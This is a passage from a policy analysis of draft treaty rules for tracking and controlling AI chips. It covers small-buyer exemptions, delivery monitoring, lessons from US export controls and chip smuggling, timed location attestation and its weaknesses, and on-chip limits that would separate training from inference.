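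The scrap rule has no exception for small owners. Article V would let a university keep eight H100s in its own building without inspectors. If one failed, the university would apparently have to keep it until the treaty body oversaw its destruction.

### Could a small buyer still own a new chip?

Article V exempts small sets of chips, but nobody may combine them past the limit, move them between sites to defeat monitoring or use them for banned training. Scher and colleagues explain that states must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, but only those above one H100-equivalent.

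The exemption and Article VI's tracking rule are compatible for chips that people already own when the treaty starts. They conflict when a small buyer orders a new chip later, because under Article VI tracking ends only when a chip is installed in a declared cluster. A university with eight chips in its own building can't meet that condition.

| Buyer in a member state | If Article VI applies to every new chip | If Article V exempts small sets |
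|---|---|---|
| Cloud company ordering 10,000 H100s | Delivery to a monitored site, after notice and approval | The same |
| Laboratory ordering eight H100s | No delivery to the laboratory; it would use chips in a monitored site remotely | Delivery after notice and approval; the state tries to monitor the sale |
| Start-up ordering one H100 | The same as the laboratory | Delivery after notice and approval; the state need not monitor the sale |
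| Gamer buying one graphics card | No sale, if the annex counts the card as an AI chip | A sale, but with 14 days' notice if the annex counts the card as an AI chip |

If Article VI applies to all new AI chips, Nvidia and AMD would lose direct sales of AI servers and workstations to laboratories, hospitals and small firms. They would keep some of that business, because these customers would rent computing time from monitored sites whose owners buy the chips. Only chips sold before the treaty could lawfully stay outside those sites, so their resale price would probably rise.

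If Article V exempts small sets, those direct sales could continue with more paperwork. But each order could include fewer chips as chips improved, because the limit is on total computing speed rather than the number of chips. Once a chip is more than twice as fast as an H100, a standard eight-chip server would exceed the limit by itself.

The drafts also leave a gap at exactly sixteen H100-equivalents, the capacity of two eight-chip H100 servers. A covered cluster has more than sixteen, while the exemption in Article V describes sets with less than sixteen.

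Whether the rules would cover gaming cards depends on the definition of an AI chip. The book's draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which would exclude gaming cards. But it also includes GPUs, and possibly any hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI, which would cover them. Under that broader definition, a shop would need to give two weeks' notice before selling a graphics card. Scher and colleagues clearly don't want this, since they set their limit to spare hobbyists.

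Their measure of a cluster's total capacity makes it unnecessary to separate AI chips from others when deciding which sites to monitor. Deliveries still need that distinction, because the rules on notice, sales and scrap apply to "AI chips" in orders of any size. The missing annex could solve this by exempting any chip below a set speed. By MIRI's estimate of consumer hardware performance, a customer would have to buy between four and eleven gaming cards at once to exceed one H100-equivalent, so a floor at that level would exempt ordinary gamers' purchases.

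The choice between the two articles also affects how easily someone could assemble a hidden cluster. Sixty-three buyers could each buy sixteen H100s for about $500,000 at 2025 prices, for a total of 1,008 chips and about $32 million. Each purchase would look ordinary, and the violation would begin only when the buyers brought the chips together. Sellers could look for customers with common owners, addresses or funding, as banks do with people who split cash deposits to avoid a reporting limit. But the purchases might go through several sellers in several countries, and only the treaty body would see all the notices.

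Scher and colleagues leave out a register of small sets of chips partly because they count on whistleblowers, who under both drafts could be suppliers as well as employees. Their other reason is that few loose chips will be unaccounted for. This is sound for chips that already exist when the treaty starts, but it holds for later years only if Article VI stops new chips from becoming loose. If small buyers can keep ordering new chips, the number outside monitored sites grows every year, and the case for a register becomes much stronger. The register could be simple, with a serial number, a named owner and a duty to report resale.

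### Nineteen thousand chips a day

The Institute for Progress estimates American companies' 2026 output at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or nearly 19,000 a day. The estimate measures computing capacity, so the number of physical chips would differ somewhat. It also leaves out Huawei and other designers outside the United States.

At that rate, notices still in their 14-day waiting period would cover about 264,000 chips at any time, and about 1.7 million chips would arrive between the register's 90-day updates. The treaty body would therefore have to keep its own running record from the notices and receipts, and check it against the states' registers.

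Large orders would keep the number of deliveries manageable for inspectors. If all 19,000 chips a day travelled in Blackwell racks, they would fill about 262 racks worldwide. If they travelled in lots of 1,000, there would be nineteen deliveries a day. A few hundred inspectors could probably attend both ends of each delivery, and many deliveries would go to the same large sites, where inspectors would already be present.

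Small orders would take up far more of the inspectors' time than their share of the chips suggests. Suppose 99 percent of a year's output were delivered in lots of 1,000 and the other 1 percent in lots of four to small buyers. The large lots would require about 6,800 deliveries and the small ones about 17,200. Inspectors could not attend them all without a much bigger staff, so they would have to approve most small sales on paper and visit a random sample of buyers. This is a practical reason to keep all new chips in monitored sites, or at least to exempt only very small orders.

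Approval would also need software, because an officer could not check 19,000 serial numbers a day. A program could reject a notice if a chip had already arrived somewhere else, if a site had ordered more chips than its power supply could run, or if no factory had reported making the chip.

### What American export controls show

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for several years. These controls are the best available test of whether companies can keep chips where they are allowed to be. The treaty would require more, but it would rely on many of the same sellers, freight companies and customers.

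On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had not knowingly diverted its technology, and that the problem arose "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia can check the company that buys from it, but the chips may change hands several times after that.

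Chips can end up somewhere other than where they were first sold. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed the machines had first gone to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. Under Article V, Malaysia would have to know where every covered cluster in the country was, and its own police would be responsible for pursuing a missing server before it reached Shanghai.

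The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia found that some inspections of its shipments had been blocked. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating. The Justice Department is investigating too. Until those inquiries finish, the case is better evidence about inspections than about smuggling. When a customer obstructs a check, the seller can refuse further sales, but it has no power to enter the building or take back the chips already there.

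The treaty would give inspectors much stronger powers. In the book's draft, a majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, and the country must open the suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Article VII also requires operators to switch off any chips whose use the treaty body can't verify, so a customer that kept inspectors out would lose the use of its chips.

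The total number of smuggled chips is much harder to establish than individual cases. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner probably includes many that belong to small lawful companies, so it is not an estimate of smuggling. A treaty body that started with the same gap in its records could not tell how many of these chips had been smuggled and how many had lawful owners who had never been asked to report them.

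Washington responded to the diversion in November 2026 by widening the controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The new rules also aim to stop restricted customers from using chips remotely through data centres in third countries. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add further controls.

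Nvidia announced its own measures on 30 November. It said it would continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products were still in permitted locations. It will also require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of chips and can supply evidence for Commerce Department audits. A new chief compliance officer will report to Huang and the board, and a new team will assess the security risks of products and customers.

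These visits resemble the receipt checks that a treaty would need, but they are weaker. A visit shows where the chips are on that day, and the customer could move them the next day. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the customers it inspects. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the checks or what penalties customers would face. The software requirement covers only one kind of customer, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for it.

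Members of Congress doubt that Nvidia's earlier checks were serious. After the company's general counsel testified in private, Representative Brian Mast said that Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic, and the public has not seen the testimony he was describing. Still, Nvidia created these posts only after its chips became central to a national security dispute, which suggests that a treaty could not rely on chip companies to build a delivery system on their own initiative.

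### Covering every buyer instead of one country

A treaty that covered every buyer would remove some of the weaknesses of the American export controls. A smuggler today needs only a front company in a country where the chips are legal, because a server can stay in Malaysia without breaking any rule until someone sends it on to China. Under the treaty, servers like this would have to be kept in monitored sites in every country. If one disappeared, inspectors could start looking for it before it crossed a border.

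Demand for smuggled chips would also fall if China joined the treaty, because Chinese companies could buy chips openly, with the same presumption of approval as French companies. China's government, which now has little reason to help enforce American rules, would share responsibility for finding hidden clusters. The rules might also change less often. Which sales to China are legal now depends on American policy, which shifted when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there.

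Countries outside the treaty would still face something like export controls, and could use the same kind of front company to get around them. The presumption of approval between members might even make this easier, since officials would be inclined to approve sales to a front in any member state. Scher and colleagues would reduce the temptation by allowing outsiders to rent chips in member states, where monitors could check how they were used, though they would consider banning that too. This is more generous than the new American rules, which restrict remote use based on who the user is rather than what the user does.

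The wider coverage would burden honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worries that the five-country rule will vilify a whole region. A universal rule wouldn't single anyone out, but it would impose similar requirements on every large buyer in the world, including those in the United States.

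The treaty would also have to meet a much higher standard than export controls, which can succeed without stopping every chip because they aim to leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have. Most officials would call the controls a success if 99 percent of chips stayed where they should. Under a superintelligence ban, the other 1 percent could supply dozens of hidden sites, each able to finish a forbidden training run.

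## Can a chip prove where it is?

If chips could report their position at any hour, a treaty body could notice a missing server between inspections. But most ways of locating a device are easy to fake. Satellite positioning (GPS) is accurate to a few metres outdoors, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that faking those signals can cost as little as $200. IAPS instead recommends timing how quickly a chip answers a message.

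### How a reply time limits the distance

A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. This is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the software it runs. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is unpredictable.

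Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × (t − s) / 2

Here d is the distance from the server to the chip, v is the signal speed, t is the round-trip time and s is the shortest time in which the chip could sign. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so if signing took no time, a one-millisecond round trip would put the chip at most 150 km away. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A server that doesn't know the signing time can set s to zero, which makes the circle larger than necessary, but the chip is still inside it.

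Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be just over the border in Malaysia. If the chip is there, its reply could arrive within a millisecond or two. If someone had moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a reply in five milliseconds rules Shanghai out.

Using more servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every circle at once. If a server in one city gets a reply over fibre in three milliseconds and a server in another city gets one in four, the chip is within 300 km of the first city and 400 km of the second. If the cities are 600 km apart, the circles overlap only in a strip about 100 km wide and 360 km long.

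A slow network makes the circles larger. A chip next door to the server might take 30 milliseconds to answer because of congestion or a roundabout route, and the server could then establish only that the chip was within 3,000 km. A fast reply still proves that a chip is near, because the owner can't reduce the time that light needs. But the owner can add delay, so a slow reply proves almost nothing. A rule based on this method therefore has to require the owner to show that the chip is in the right place, and treat a slow answer as a failure to do so.

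How precisely message timing can locate a chip depends as much on where the timing servers are as on how many there are. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on a rented Nvidia B200 whose provider said it was in Sofia, Bulgaria. They first timed messages between the machine and 30 reference points. The smallest circle this gave for its possible location had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik. They then timed the machine from 169 probes around the world and discarded one that reported an impossibly short time. The other 168 placed it within 44 km of the claimed data centre, mainly because one probe was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. The same method located an older V100 chip, which had fewer probes nearby, only to within 270 km.

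Alpay and Alpay measured the host machine's network port, then linked those measurements to the chip with a separate test of the chip itself. Their results show how precise the timing can be, but they don't show that a chip can sign its own replies quickly and steadily enough to match that precision.

IAPS expects location checks to be precise to about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method of calculation and other conditions. That is often enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is mainly what export controls require. Enforcing the draft treaties would require knowing which building it is in. If a thief moved a thousand H100s from a monitored site to a warehouse across town, a distant server would not detect the move.

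The treaty body could fix this by installing a landmark inside each monitored site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the device can be very precise. But the timing would have to be precise too, because one kilometre of fibre adds only ten microseconds to a round trip. If a chip's signing time varied by a millisecond, the server couldn't distinguish the monitored site from a warehouse 100 km away.

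### What engineers have built

Engineers have already demonstrated the basic method on Nvidia's H100, which came out before the draft treaties were written. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used rented Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, so a regulator might not need to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the prototype as rudimentary but successful.

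By one estimate, the software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or about $25,000 per server. Even the higher figure is about what 400 H100s cost in 2025.

Nvidia introduced its own version, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install the program to monitor their chips' health, integrity and inventory. According to TRT World, it relies on confidential computing, hardware features that protect data while a chip is working on it, and estimates a chip's location from communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia expected to support its Blackwell chips first and was exploring ways to include the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the still older Ampere generation.

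CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Coverage will rise once Nvidia's new requirement for specialist AI cloud companies abroad takes effect.

Fleet Intelligence shows that the timing method can work as a commercial product. But it was built for customers who want to know where their chips are, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. Even where installation is compulsory, someone must know which chips should be reporting. A customer with 5,000 chips could install the program on 4,000 and sell the rest, and Nvidia or the Commerce Department would catch this only by comparing the reports with sales records.

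### How a cheat could fool the clock

To work out how far away the chip could be, the server has to assume a speed for the signal. If it assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, no trick on the network can make a chip look closer than it is. But internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the circle that could contain the chip is often too large to be useful. A regulator may prefer to assume the speeds that internet traffic usually reaches, which gives a much smaller circle.

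A cheat can make a chip seem closer than it is by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable for private use. Traffic on it avoids most of the usual delays. If a server assumes that each millisecond of round trip means 50 km, but the private line covers 100 km in that time, the chip could be twice as far away as it seems.

A cheat could also copy a chip's secret key into another device and leave that device near the server as a decoy, where it could answer quickly while the real chip worked elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's confidential computing isn't meant to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract the keys with tools such as a focused ion beam, which cuts into a chip at microscopic scale.

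Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to update the same counter, and the order in which they finish differs from one chip to the next. The server sends a different starting number each time, which changes the race, so a cheater can't replay an old answer. They ran the program on 24 H200s and matched a single new measurement to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better of two measurements, they made no mistakes.

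This result is promising, but the sample was very small, and a registry might need to distinguish millions of chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the pattern survives transport, ageing and changes in temperature, or that nobody could simulate it.

The test is also slow, and the server has to subtract its run time of about 2.9 seconds before it can calculate a distance. If someone cheated by making the program run one percent faster, for example by overclocking the chip, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of about 2,900 km by fibre. For now, this kind of fingerprint is better at identifying a chip than locating it.

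The method would suit the treaty's factory monitoring, because a chip's fingerprint must be recorded before the chip can be checked against it. Inspectors could take the fingerprint during final testing, when each chip gets its serial number. For chips already in use, someone would have to visit the owners and make sure the machines being measured were genuine.

Landmarks are another weak point. Avellar and Grunewald warn that whoever takes over a landmark can falsify its timings directly. They recommend a central register of chips and their approved locations, and many landmarks near the countries where the risk of diversion is highest. IAPS thinks such a register would make large-scale faking impractical for most cheaters other than governments.

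### The Chip Security Act

The main American attempt to require location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster helped sponsor a House version. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, and would have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill gave the industry 180 days to comply.

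The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a slower version in March 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add similar language to the annual defence bill. It would require the Commerce Department to report on possible methods within 210 days of the law taking effect, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. Every covered AI chip sent abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could show whether someone had illegally diverted it to a country of concern.

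A location signal would qualify as the mechanism, but so would regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's site, or regular statements from an American company that it still controls all its chips and can account for them. An American cloud provider could therefore run a data centre in Malaysia without location software. The Commerce Department would choose which method to require, and could set different rules for different regions or companies.

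The text has other limits that matter for a treaty. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, and it does not direct the department to require hardware changes for location checks. It exempts foundries such as TSMC unless they also design the chip. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage to foreign competitors. But the department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would begin the chip register that the draft treaties lack. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips could have to supply information for it.

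Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest owner could move or borrow chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also thinks the deadlines are far too long. The June text would let the department require stronger mechanisms after a further study, but that study could take two years and the new requirement could take another two.

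The industry objects that the technology isn't ready. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a technical review first. In March 2026, the association called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column against the Act, quotes that phrase.

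Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in private technical discussions that they could of course comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't answer requests for comment, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that relayed the interview. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he isn't a neutral source. But Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports his account, because the company would hardly rely on it for government audits if it thought tracking was infeasible.

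The association's word "untested" is easier to defend. Nobody has published a test in which a skilled opponent tried to fool a large network of landmarks, and Fleet Intelligence covers a small share of the world's chips.

Cost is a weaker objection. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that location signals were the cheapest of the Act's options, according to Infobae. MIT Technology Review also considers them the hardest to evade. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more staff and $12 million through 2031. It also puts the cost of the bill's new mandate on companies below $214 million a year, but that mandate covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export licence. The estimate excludes what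 exporters would spend on the location mechanisms, because those are legally a condition of the licence.

The Townhall column's commercial argument is stronger. Its author, a former congressman, voted in 1998 to put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He writes that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears that customers will avoid tracked chips in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The treaty would address much of this concern, because Huawei's chips would have to meet the same requirements as Nvidia's in every member state.

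By early December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval the three measures needed, and that negotiators had changed them very little. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

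Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the hearing at which Jensen Huang admitted that chips had been smuggled. In 2025 Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, The Korea Times reported. That complexity is a good argument for location checks, because a server can time a chip's reply no matter how many companies have resold the chip.

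Huang's prepared testimony offered Fleet Intelligence as part of the solution to chip smuggling, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted Nvidia's existing checks and disputed Huang's claim that he had counted every chip held by Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A signed reply from each chip would settle this kind of dispute much better than a visit, at least for chips that were switched on.

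### Would China trust the same check?

The prospect of location tracking has already caused Nvidia trouble in China. In 2025 China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned the company about whether such features could be backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia said that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors, and argued that both were a bad idea.

As Transformer notes, timing a chip's reply requires neither of these things. The check identifies the chip and estimates its distance from the server, without revealing the data the chip is processing. But the regulator has some grounds for suspicion, because the check depends on Nvidia software that runs in the customer's data centre and communicates with Nvidia's servers. A Chinese operator would have to trust that the software did nothing else, and that a later update would not change that.

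A chip's attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that issued its key. American export controls can rely on Nvidia's keys because Nvidia has to obey American law and the suspected cheats are its customers. The treaty would also have to check the United States, and an American government that wanted to hide a data centre could order Nvidia to make decoys that signed as genuine chips. China could do the same with Huawei.

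The November text requires consensus between the two countries, so neither could impose its own company's system on the other. There are several ways around this, but each takes time or requires giving something up.

One option is to add a separate security processor that both sides trust, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip. In one version, an attempt to open the enclosure or extract the processor's key would make the chip destroy itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one to two years to develop, plus another year to mass-produce and add to existing chips. That would be faster than designing new AI chips, but would take far longer than the 120 days the drafts allow for covered clusters.

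A chip with the kind of security hardware described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* could also limit what it reveals, by timing its own messages to several landmarks, calculating its position and reporting only that it was in an allowed area. The operators of a military data centre might accept this more readily than a system that let foreign servers locate the site. But the other side would then have to trust the chip's calculation, so the hardware would have to resist tampering even by the government that owned it.

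The most cautious approach is to avoid trusting chips at all. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which inspectors check what chips do by tapping the network cables, repeating samples of the computation and monitoring the site physically. The design needs no digital component that both sides trust. Because inspectors would already be on site, the treaty might not need location signals from chips in large monitored sites.

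Location checks would be more useful for the sets of up to sixteen chips that the drafts may let people keep elsewhere. Inspectors could not attend every delivery to these buyers, but they could easily check on them by having the chips send a timed reply once a week. Most of these buyers are universities and small firms that would not know how to extract a chip's key.

### Smugglers, governments and silent chips

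Against ordinary smugglers, the method works best on chips that are running and connected to the internet. A smuggler who resells servers in Shanghai can't make them respond to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds. He would have to extract the key from each chip or keep the chips offline. Either would make the goods more expensive or less useful, which is all export controls need to do.

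The method can't locate a chip between the factory and the data centre, because a chip in a crate can't sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald stress that it therefore wouldn't detect a diversion in transit. The first sign would come when the chip failed to report from its destination, so if a buyer had two months to install new hardware, a smuggler would have a two-month lead.

Some owners may run their chips on isolated networks for security, where the chips couldn't respond to a location check. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, cites these offline installations as a reason to allow audits instead. An owner might also refuse the software update. Alpay and Alpay note that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation models, don't give users access to attestation, so gaming cards might be outside the system even if the treaty's missing annex counted them as AI chips.

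A registered chip's failure to respond could trigger an inspection. But a chip may also be offline for an innocent reason, such as being a spare, in repair or waiting for a building to get power. If one percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips were offline on a typical day, the treaty body would have about 200,000 cases to explain. It would need to group them by owner and look for patterns, such as a thousand chips from one buyer that all stopped responding in the same week.

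Other checks don't depend on the chip's software. Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, in which the authorities pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. Operators already remove and replace chips, and in a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. If one percent of the chips on a register were missing, 299 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. The treaty body would have to exempt these returns from its rule requiring 14 days' notice of every transfer.

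| Check | Does it work on a chip that is offline or never updated? | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies to landmark servers | No, although the chip's silence is a warning | Extract the key for a decoy; use dark fibre; take over a landmark |
| Inspection on site | Yes | Show dummy servers with copied serial numbers |
| Live video tour directed by an inspector | Yes | Stage the site, or feed in generated video |
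| Random return of a chip | Yes | Send a replica or relabelled chip, or rush the real one back in time |

On-site inspections and signed replies from chips work better together. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they used dummy servers with copied labels to fool on-site inspectors. An inspector who switched on a sample of the machines and had each one sign a random number would have exposed the dummies, which can't do this.

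A government that wants to break the treaty is a much harder opponent than a smuggler. It can afford a laboratory to extract keys, lay its own fibre and put pressure on the company that issued the keys. It also controls the networks on its territory, but that control only lets it slow replies down. A landmark guarded by the other side, perhaps in an embassy, would therefore still give valid upper limits on a chip's distance.

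Such a government would find it easier to keep chips off the register than to use any of these tricks. A landmark can check only registered chips, and a secret project would use chips that it bought through front companies before the treaty or that its own factory never declared. If the government instead left the treaty openly, it could disconnect every data centre on the same day. The treaty body would know at once that something was wrong, but its location records would start to go out of date.

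## Could chips be built to refuse forbidden work?

Both drafts allow controls inside chips, but neither depends on them. Article VII requires continuous on-site checks of how operators use every covered cluster and lets the treaty body choose the methods. These include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and on-chip mechanisms, which are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report, limit or stop its use. Operators may also have to declare what their chips are doing, and the treaty body can rerun that work to see whether the results match.

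Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors first because they think today's remote monitoring probably has security flaws that owners could exploit. Until remote monitoring improves, a site would have to accept continuous in-person monitoring or keep its chips off. They still want on-chip mechanisms, since finer control would allow more permitted work with fewer inspections. Their notes on whistleblowers list chips made "without mandated security features" among the violations worth reporting, although no article yet mandates such a feature.

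### Which limits would a chip designer have to build?

The treaty body could also restrict how chips run. The drafts don't assign these restrictions to particular companies, but only the chip's designer has the access needed to implement most of the restrictions.

| Limit in Article VII | Purpose | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth and delay between chips | To allow running a model but not training one | The data-centre operator, by changing network equipment; the designer, for links built into the chip |
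| Operations per second | The same | The designer, in firmware or hardware |
| Memory bandwidth | The same | The designer, in firmware or hardware |
| Numerical precision | To separate AI from other work | The designer, by disabling some arithmetic circuits |

A chip restricted to 64-bit arithmetic would be very slow for AI, which mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. It would still be useful for weather forecasting, because many scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers.

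A cap on operations per second is less selective. At a tenth of their normal speed, 10,000 H100s would need about twelve days instead of 1.2 to reach the banned 10^24 operations, which would give inspectors more time to notice. But the cap would also cut the site's legal work to a tenth.

### Counting operations on the chip

The treaty sets its limits in numbers of operations, so the most direct control would be a meter that the owner can't alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs for such a meter.

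The cheapest option is to use the counters already built into chips. Nvidia's H100 has them for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. But engineers built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

A second design scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each one controls a piece of essential circuitry and holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that each block would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against tampering.

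The third approach puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It monitors every instruction and data transfer, so it can count operations without double-counting. One enclosure is easier to defend than 10,000 blocks, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and sealed processors for treaties.

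Even a perfect meter would not show whether a chip had broken the treaty, because the treaty limits training and not computation in general. A banned training run on 10,000 H100s would take 10^20 operations per chip, or about 28 hours at the average speed Scher and colleagues assume. The meter would show the same total for a chip that spent those 28 hours answering chatbot questions.

The treaty body would therefore need to know what kind of work the chip was counting. Software can estimate this from power use, network traffic and memory activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using data from cooperative users. At that accuracy, they would mislabel about 50 jobs a day at a site running 1,000. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

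Under the drafts' counting rule, an 8-bit operation counts as a full operation, although it does less work than a 16-bit one, so that nobody can halve their total by using shorter numbers. A meter would therefore also have to record how many operations the chip performed in each number format, not just its overall workload.

### Slowing the links between chips

Training a model uses far more communication between chips than running the finished model does. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. In a common arrangement, many chips work on different data at the same time, combine their adjustments, and repeat.

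For a model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit form, one full set of adjustments is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one gigabyte a second takes 140 seconds, so 100,000 such exchanges would take more than five months. A user's question and the model's reply are only a few kilobytes of text, which the same link carries in microseconds.

Large models complicate this because they don't fit on one chip, so several chips have to share the model and exchange data quickly while it runs. The proposed solution is a pod, a small group of chips with fast links inside and slow links to everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that pods of around a hundred chips may be small enough, since developers usually spread training over thousands. Its goal is to slow the outside links enough that a large training run would take, for example,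 100 times as long.

That target was not designed for ceilings as low as MIRI's. A hundredfold slowdown would stretch a run that takes 10,000 H100s 1.2 days to 117 days. One pod of 100 H100s, working alone at full speed, would also reach 10^24 operations in 117 days, and would reach the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models in about twelve. So the links would delay a banned run by months, and inspectors would still have to catch it in that time.

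Pods of sixteen chips would lengthen the larger training run to two years. Each pod's memory could hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so pods that small could still run many models.

The great advantage of this method is that it doesn't need new chips. Operators could replace cables and switches in existing data centres, and inspectors could check the result on site. Barnett and colleagues give data-centre controls, including limits on links, their top readiness grade, which means no technological obstacle remains. Makers of network equipment, including Nvidia, would have the most work to do at first.

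Building the limit into the chip is much harder. Ansari describes a proposal that came out of a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, which would restrict chips to communicating at less than one gigabyte a second outside an approved pod. The H100 already has fast links within a group of chips, but it doesn't enforce a boundary around that group. Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative, the lowest of four grades.

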